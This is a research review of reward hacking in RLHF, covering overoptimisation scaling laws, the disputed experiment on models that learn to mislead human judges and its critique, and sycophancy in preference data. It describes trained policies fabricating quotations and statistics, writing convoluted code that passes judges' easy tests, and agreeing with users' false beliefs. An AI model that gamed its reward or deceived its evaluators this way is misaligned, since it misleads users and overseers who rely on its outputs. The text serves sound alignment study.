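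Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy and found that both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for the two policies. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. One explanation they offer is that this kind of training only reweights answers the starting model could already give, so a larger model has better answers available but doesn't exploit the proxy's errors any more than a smaller one.

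That comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating it. Their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They consider it plausible that later systems will be, and say the scaling laws may then break down.

They also tested the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

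### What repeated labelling could gain

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what a developer gains by retraining the reward model on fresh labels between rounds of training. Suppose that k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the k rounds together give

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one raises the gold score by βd log k. If α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 6, the gold score is 0.6 after one round, 2.7 after two and 4.8 after four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, and the gain is larger for policies that move further.

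The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for very short rounds, because the underlying formula does. Relabelling does not reduce the losses from noise, because they affect α. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, and the formula describes a best case in which every new label is correct by definition.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried repeated labelling with people, retraining their models about once a week. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, but two thirds of these involved answers from models already improved with human feedback. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports the direction of the effect that the formula predicts, though not its size. The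 judges were crowdworkers like those who had supplied the labels, so the test could not reveal mistakes that crowdworkers share.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They treat answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect reading of the data cannot find anything better than the best of those 2M. The expected best of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Distance from the starting model imposes a separate limit, and whichever limit is lower applies:

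gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons in the data. The sensible choice is to let K grow with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p is one in a hundred, 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7, and a million support about 9.

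The team tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. There were statistical grounds for preferring √(log M) to log M only for the two larger proxies. Either logarithmic curve implies that returns diminish very steeply. Raising M 500-fold, as in this experiment, increases √(log M) by about 40%.

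The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The team selected and reweighted existing answers but did not train a policy.

In a further test, Aouad and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to make the gold model's choices probabilistic, which reversed about a third of the labels. The same curve still fit, but less closely.

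Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also studied noisy labels. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and used them to select from up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In noisy runs, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was the starting model with no selection.

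In both studies the noise is random, so neither tests the effect of a bias that raters share.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that under best-of-n sampling, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. If this holds, a developer who can score a sample of answers with the true reward can calculate the best n using an algorithm the team provides.

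The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any bounded measure of quality. If the only good answers are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 1%, the chance of picking a good answer is 11% with one sample, 13% with two, 9% with seven and 63% with a hundred, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may be true of many reward models.

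Another of their tests shows why a reward model's average accuracy can be misleading. They built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring 5% of answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, a method that sometimes picked lower-scoring answers achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n sampling, which concentrates on the 5% that the proxy misjudged.

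### Whether larger policies exploit a reward model sooner

The finding that policy size hardly matters now looks less general. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) studied reward models that give their judgement in words. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It labelled pairs of stories for reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which then trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the reward model chose one, and the policy learned from the choice.

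The experiment compared "Answer-Only" judges, which gave a verdict immediately, with "Thinking" judges, which wrote out their reasoning first. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest peak but reached it near step 130 and then began to decline. With an Answer-Only judge of the same size, the largest policy again reached the highest rating, but at step 450.

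Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say that their data do not establish this. Their result is hard to compare with the 2022 one, partly because they count training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence. If a larger policy changes more with each step, it would peak after fewer steps than a smaller one even if both peaked at the same KL divergence. The uncertainty estimates also leave out differences between repeated training runs. Still, the contrast between the two judges makes it unlikely that policy size has one fixed effect on exploitation.

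Mahmoud and colleagues found no effect of policy size in their checklist experiments. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited points that all three reference judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Because this measure requires all three judges to reject a point, the true share of wrongly credited points is probably higher.

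The quality of the judge mattered far more in these experiments. The weak judge agreed with the reference panel on 83% of medical checklist points, and the strong judge on 92%. Across all runs, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many points as the strong one. Both made almost the same kinds of mistakes, giving credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic.

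Accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to identify a good judge, however. The Thinking judges of Raychev and colleagues were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges on human-written stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak. One Thinking judge was also a better trainer at step 250 of its own training, when its accuracy was 79%, than at step 300, when its accuracy was 82%. The test stories came from people, but during policy training the judge had to assess stories from a policy that was changing in response to its verdicts.

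Larger judges generally produced better results, even when they were larger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy did best when trained with the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge. The benefit of reward-model size that Gao and colleagues measured therefore seems to extend to newer kinds of reward model, although the Thinking judges improved less steadily with size.

### When the gold model is wrong

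A gold model is itself a reward model, so it can make the mistakes that the experiment is supposed to measure. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a small proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a tornado, which the gold model correctly gave a low score. Its top choice from 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the experiment counted it as an improvement on the correct answer.

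Errors that the gold model shares with its proxies are the most serious problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, so results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to people. Their gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gap between their scores stays small while quality falls, and the experiment underestimates reward-model exploitation. The gold model also learned from human comparisons, so it may have inherited its raters' biases, which the experiment would then count as quality.

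The same concern affects the comparison of Thinking and Answer-Only judges, because the gold model was an Answer-Only model from the same family. Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a different and much larger judge, which preferred the stories from Answer-Only training in 42 of 80 comparisons. That is too close to an even split to confirm the advantage. They also found that in one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage opened with the same line. A person who read a few dozen of the stories would quickly notice this repetition, but a gold model that is shown only one pair at a time cannot detect it.

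Mahmoud and colleagues found flaws in their checklist that show how much a gold standard can miss. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they didn't.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. With training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. An experiment in the style of Gao and colleagues would have recorded this training as a success if it had used checklist scores from the best available judges as the gold standard.

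### The same failure with human judges

Researchers had observed overoptimisation before anyone built a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. They then asked human labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

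Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labellers' approval fell. Eventually, labellers tended to reject the summaries that the reward model predicted they would like. The worst policies were far from ordinary practice. The team published samples from one with a KL divergence of 250, while their final models stayed between 14 and 18. Labellers preferred the final models' summaries to the human-written ones.

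This is clear evidence of reward-model exploitation, because the people whose judgement the reward model was meant to predict were not fooled. The posts and summaries were short, which made them easier to judge, and the researchers trained the labellers closely after an earlier project in which labellers had approved summaries that its researchers thought poor. In the new project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where answers are difficult to check.

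Stiennon and colleagues also found that their larger reward model gave more weight to length than people do. They had people make small edits that improved a summary while shortening it. Other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% of the time. As in the later synthetic experiments, reward models improved slowly with scale. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

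Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of that reward model. The scores diverged at every policy size they tried, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, but with larger reward models the policy could be optimised further before this happened.

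The split test detects errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but it probably misses many others. Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way, in which case their scores rise together and the test does not detect the error. The two models share an architecture and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so any bias common to those workers enters both halves of the data.

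The team also collected new judgements from crowdworkers at several stages of training. Approval rose substantially, but it did not match the reward model's predictions. A significant part of the mismatch arose because the policy's answers had drifted away from those in the reward model's training data. Comparing the predictions with the new judgements measures the difference between R-train and R-human directly, without a gold model, but it doesn't show how much of the approval the policy deserved.

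One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate the two failures. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the respondent admits not knowing and suggests searching online. The other answer is a fluent explanation that wrongly states that there are 270 electors in total and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that it erred because it had trained only on answers written by models, and a person had written one of these two. But a crowdworker who didn't know the numbers might well have made the same choice, in which case the reward model would have predicted its raters correctly.

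## The disputed experiment on models that learn to mislead human judges

Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from policies trained with RLHF and checked those judgments against a separate record of which outputs were correct, so the experiment could catch mistakes that people and reward models share. People approved more of the outputs after RLHF training, although hardly any more were correct, and they accepted wrong outputs much more often.

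Wen and colleagues named this behaviour U-Sophistry, where U stands for "unintended". They contrast it with I-Sophistry, misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose through prompts, training examples or rewards built to be exploited. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to a critique on the conference's 2026 blog track, faults in the training setup probably produced much of the effect, and the experiment is closer to I-Sophistry.

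### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people with no time limit had answered each question, and their combined verdict serves as the correct answer. Wen's team cut the four answer options to two, keeping the correct one and the wrong one that had received the most votes. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. Only the choice counted towards correctness, so a policy could improve its argument without improving its score on R*.

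The programming task uses APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each (sample inputs with known outputs), and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all.

Both starting policies had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. For the programming task, they trained Deepseek-Coder on about 2,100 reference solutions. They then optimised each policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF.

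### Three training rewards

The reading policy had two versions, each trained on a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments, taken from an earlier study of AI debate whose evaluators had no time limit. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on ChatbotArena, a website where people type in their own prompts and pick the better of two models' answers.

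For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, judges usually checked a program by running a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the rule gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes the two simplest APPS tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that most of the starting policy's programs already passed.

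The rule imitated the judges well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one judge and another. Full correctness correlated with the judges' verdicts at only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted those verdicts better than full correctness did.

### How people judged the outputs

For the reading task, the team hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a training round. For the programming task, they hired 20 computer science or electronic engineering students and kept 10. They dropped reading judges who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with every argument, and programming judges who were careless or seemed to have submitted ChatGPT's work. This should have made the remaining judges harder to fool than the original group.

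Judges on the reading task had three minutes with the passage, the question, and the policy's answer and argument. The passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so judges could look things up in it but not read it through. Judges on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. No judge knew whether an output came from the policy before or after training or judged the same question twice.

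Judges chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A reading judge earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. A programming judge earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong one given with full confidence. A programming judge who was guessing therefore did best by claiming full confidence, which earned $5 on average, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers and warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The scheme doesn't favour approval over rejection, though, so it shouldn't have produced the main result.

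### Approval without correctness

Approval rose in every setting and correctness barely moved. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
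| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts wrong outputs that judges approved and correct outputs that they did not approve. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the policy got wrong cannot explain the rise.

A little arithmetic shows where the extra approvals went. Approved outputs are either correct or wrong, errors are either approved wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and correct outputs are either approved or rejected. It follows that

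share of outputs that are wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2.

With the general reward, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, nearly the whole 9.4-point rise in approval. The estimates for the other two settings assume that correctness didn't change. In programming, approved wrong outputs then account for the entire rise in approval of about 14 points. With the task-specific reward, they rose by about 11 points while approved correct answers fell by about 5, so the judges became worse at recognising good answers as well as bad ones. Their final error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, although part of it comes from counting "unsure" as a rejection.

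R-human − R* grew by 11.2 points under the general reward. There is no comparable figure for R-train − R-human because the experiment's reward scores are raw.

The samples were small. The team drew 250 questions per setting and kept 200, half of which the policy got right both before and after training and half of which it got wrong both times. Each false positive rate is therefore based on about 100 questions. If every output had one judge, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such rates by about 7 points, and the observed rises are between 18 and 24 points. Error rates also rose for 71% of individual judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain because it had ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

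The judges also didn't put in less effort on the trained policy's outputs. Judges on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions. Judges on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and ran slightly more tests on them.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The starting policy already invented evidence, but judges often caught it because it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Training made the inventions more plausible. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, both versions of the policy defended the wrong option. The starting policy offered a loose argument about publishers' savings. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations, with named economists and sums in the billions, and Wen and colleagues describe these as fabricated. The judge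 replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Real quotations could mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both the starting policy and the trained policy answered that they are aliens. A judge noticed that the lines quoted by the starting policy did not support its answer. The trained policy quoted more convincing lines from the story, and the judge accepted them as proof. Checking that those quotations were genuine would not have exposed the error. On other questions, judges could tell that the starting policy was wrong because it defended one option and then switched to the other, whereas the trained policy usually argued for the same option throughout.

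In programming, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a judge tried, while those from the trained policy often passed all of the judge's three to five tests, even when they did worse on the full set. In one case the judge approved a program from the trained policy that passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and rejected one from the starting policy that passed 58.3%. The rejected program had its logic in a short helper function, where the error was easy to see. The approved program used nested loops and conditions that the judge couldn't follow, so the judge relied on tests, which the program passed. Across the wrong programs, training led to fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

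Judges also looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these, which is an improvement in itself, but it removed a cue the judges relied on to find programs that were wrong for other reasons.

Part of the programming result can be explained without hard-to-read code. The model was rewarded for passing easy tests and the judges also ran easy tests, so a program that handles easy inputs will pass both. Hard-to-read code probably added to the effect by making judges more likely to rely on testing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

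### Training on correctness itself

As a control, the team trained policies directly on R*, which rewarded only a correct choice or a fully working program. They then collected human verdicts on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the imperfect rewards.

The control rules out the simple explanation that this kind of reinforcement learning makes outputs more persuasive regardless of what is rewarded. It also shows that human approval can fail to reflect a real improvement. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the arguments, so they stayed unconvincing and left many judges unsure even when the answer was right. In the programming task, judges became more confident and better calibrated.

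Since the control changes only the reward, it supports the claim that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading behaviour. The later dispute was over whether those rewards were imperfect in the way ordinary ones are, which the control doesn't test.

### What each setting can say about the two failures

The programming setting has no learned reward model, so it cannot demonstrate reward-model exploitation in the usual sense. The team designed the reward to match a hurried judge's check. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a reward model had learned that habit almost perfectly. The policy's programs pass the reward's check and then human review, but they are not correct any more often. This is rater exploitation with most of the reward-model error removed by design. The experiment does not test whether a network trained on programmers' verdicts would learn the same habit.

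The general reward for the reading task comes from a reward model trained on real preferences from ChatbotArena, where website users judged answers to their own prompts. The Upwork judges were a different group, yet what the policy learned in order to score well with this reward model also worked on them. That is consistent with a bias inherited from the website users, but proving it would require finding the same weakness in the ChatbotArena labels.

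In principle, the task-specific reward is the closest to what an ordinary pipeline would use, because it predicts human verdicts on exactly this kind of answer. But the critique found that it lacked something essential.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, initially wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task from the original code and, in simulation, reproduced the pattern of reward rising and correctness slipping during training under the general reward. About 98% of their trained policy's answers chose the same option letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The original team had not known that their published starting policy already chose B 88.5% of the time.

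A policy that always answers B ignores the passage and is right about half the time on two-option questions. Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found two faults in the code.

During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. They therefore had little means of distinguishing true claims about the story from false ones, and could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The task-specific model had also learned from human verdicts without the passage, so it could not have learned to check answers against the text.

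The policy was also missing most of each passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 could take at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less was needed. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened passages. In about 86–88% of cases, it rated the shortened passage as insufficient to answer the question.

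These faults largely explain why correctness stayed flat. A policy that could work out 12–14% of the answers and had to guess the rest would be right about 56–57% of the time at best, unless general knowledge helped it. The original policy began at about 52%, so it had little to gain from becoming more accurate, but it could still earn more reward by arguing better for whichever option it picked.

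Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions these features of the setup, which is nearly right. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The code for the programming task had milder versions of the same fault. It cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged denser code, which would be harder for judges to read. They did not test this by retraining the programming policy.

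### What the rerun found

For the reading task with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, and replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to make room for it. They also had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it judged correctness and could see which quotations really appeared in the story.

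With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. The original policy had ended at about 50%. The trained policy also favoured one letter less heavily.

The researchers then put the missing-information faults back while keeping the newer model and the revised instructions, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, since little else differed between the two runs.

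The same run undermines part of the critics' own account. They write that the hacking in the original simulation is "entirely due to" the missing information. If that were so, restoring the faults should have brought it back. But they define reward hacking as the reward going up while correctness goes down, and by that definition the run with shortened passages showed none. Something else they changed must matter as well, either the newer model or the revised instructions. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which change mattered. Their more cautious conclusion, that the original pattern is fragile, fits the evidence better.

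Their definition also differs from the original definition of U-Sophistry, which requires people to approve more outputs without a matching gain in correctness. Correctness doesn't have to fall, and in the original run it fell by less than two points. No one showed judges the answers from the rerun with shortened passages. If the reward rose in that run while accuracy stayed near 50%, the policy may have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and judges might well have approved more of its wrong answers.

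No one judged the outputs of the corrected run, which was still wrong on 28% of questions. Suppose its wrong answers had become as convincing as those in the original experiment, where the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that judges accept) rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Judges would have wrongly accepted 24% of all answers before training, when 51% were wrong, and about 20% after training. The policy would be more useful overall, but its wrong answers would be harder to catch. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this policy from one that became more accurate without becoming more misleading.

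### The original team's defence

Chandna and colleagues discussed their findings with the original team. The critics report that the team considered the reward models' flaws an intrinsic part of the design, because realistic human evaluation also involves truncation and limited information. The first author pointed out that human judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either.

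This point has some merit. A rater with three minutes to judge a passage that takes 15 minutes to read must rely heavily on how good the argument sounds, much like a reward model without the passage. Developers also train models on questions that raters cannot check, and a reward model that never lacked information would imitate those raters poorly. Withholding the passage from the reward model is defensible if the aim was to study weak supervision.

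The defence is weaker on other points. The judges in the debate study had other sources of information about whether an argument was right, while the reward model had none. More importantly, limits on raters are a reason to restrict the reward model, but they don't justify hiding nine tenths of the passage from the policy. Hiding that text removed most of the policy's chance to earn approval by being right, and an ordinary developer who noticed the problem would fix it.

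The reply also fits poorly with how Wen and colleagues presented the work. They described a "standard RLHF pipeline" and behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and they contrasted their work with studies that used deliberately brittle rewards. If the flaws were deliberate, the experiment demonstrates what can happen under weak supervision, which is a useful but narrower claim. The misleading behaviour could still be unintended in the plain sense that nobody asked the policy to deceive anyone or designed a reward for deception.

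Another experiment in the original paper bears on the same distinction. The team tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers had earlier used a similar method to catch a model trained to sabotage its code whenever a trigger appeared. That method separated good programs from bad almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors built for deliberate sophistry may not work on the unintended kind. That seems right, plausibly because the sabotaged model changes its behaviour in response to a trigger, which gives the probe something definite to detect. A policy that simply writes a wrong program may have no comparable internal signal.

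### What the human verdicts still show

The faults affected training but not the human judges, who had the full passage or could run the program, didn't know which policy they were judging, and earned more for being right. In all three settings, the judges accepted wrong outputs much more often after training. The critique offers a better explanation of why the reading policy learned to argue instead of answer, but it gives no reason to doubt that the judges were misled.

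The missing passage even makes one part of the result more striking, because the reading policy improved its arguments against a scorer that couldn't look anything up, and those arguments then worked on people who could. Persuasive habits learned from an uninformed scorer can therefore carry over to better-informed judges, at least when those judges are short of time. The experiment didn't include longer time limits or subject experts, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of judges with varying abilities as a limitation.

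The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead human judges. Its largest increases in the false positive rate come from the reading task, where the policy had little to gain from accuracy. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much inflated for that reason, and their rerun shows that a policy given the passage gains a great deal from being right. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the policy received most problem descriptions in full, but the reward for that task was a rule chosen to match the judges' weakness.

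The two sides disagree less about the danger than the exchange suggests. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' reactions. But they doubt this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when hired raters give the feedback.

The risk plausibly depends on whether accuracy or persuasion is the easier route to a higher reward. A policy will probably gain more from accuracy if it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. Otherwise, the policy can raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. Neither condition held in the original reading experiment. Real training data will contain some prompts like that, such as questions about obscure facts that neither the model nor the rater can answer, but neither team measured how many.

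### Later work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment with human judges, with or without the missing passages. The original result is still accepted in at least part of the literature. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cited it in April as demonstrating that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate.

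The closest later test replaces the human judges with AI ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports on policies trained on arithmetic word problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy did not become more accurate under that reward. When the researchers repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead, its accuracy on 500 new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.3 to 9.6). Late in training, the strongest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. The strongest judge approved one answer in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

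This resembles the original experiment and its control on R*, but the problems here are only a few sentences long and the policy demonstrably could improve. Accuracy can therefore stay flat under a judge's reward even when no information is missing, and a weak judge may be enough to cause this. However, the comparison covers only two training runs per policy, and a small AI model overlooking a wrong sum is little evidence of whether a person would.

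Two other studies support parts of the mechanism. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In one test against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The critique says something similar happened by accident in the reading task, where persuasion was nearly all the policy could improve. Because the study rewarded persuasion explicitly, it shows how readily fabrication grows under such a reward but not how often ordinary rewards resemble it.

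*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared assistants before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating from evaluators rose by 48% to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (creating a false impression with true statements). Rater exploitation would predict that ratings and misleading language rise together. But these ratings don't measure how often people take a wrong answer for a right one, as the disputed experiment did, because an evaluator can give an answer top marks for its tone or usefulness without believing every claim in it.

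## Sycophancy in preference data: what raters prefer and what reward models prefer

Developers keep raters' comparisons, so researchers can check which answers the raters preferred and then have a reward model score the same pairs. Doing both can identify the source of the bias, which Shapira and colleagues left open because they did only the scoring.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts a 60% rate has reproduced their bias, while one that predicts 80% has exaggerated it.

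This comparison is easy to get wrong because a reward model's predicted probabilities differ from its choices. If 60% of raters would choose the agreeing answer in every pair, a reward model that has learned this perfectly gives that answer a slightly higher score every time, so it picks it in 100% of pairs. A researcher who counts only which answer scored higher would wrongly conclude that the model greatly exaggerates the raters' preference. Converting the difference in scores into a predicted probability with the Bradley-Terry formula is safer, but most of the audits below count choices.

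### Twenty-three features of a preferred answer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first full attempt to trace sycophancy to human feedback. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five deferred to users. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so the team looked for the cause in that feedback.

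They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' judgements from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The team then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)].

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore capture most of what a large reward model could learn from these labels.

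No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had one of the largest effects. It stayed near the top in analyses that left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

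The regression shows a preference for agreement, but much of that agreement may be harmless. GPT-4 assessed which answer better fitted the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and an answer that respects a request for vegetarian recipes fits the user's preferences without flattering them. Controlling for truthfulness helps only to the extent that GPT-4 labelled it accurately.

### Misconceptions and their corrections

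To test agreement with clearly false claims, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they compared a sycophantic answer that argued for it against two kinds of correction. The bare correction was a single line, such as "I don't think that's right," and the explained correction was a paragraph refuting the claim.

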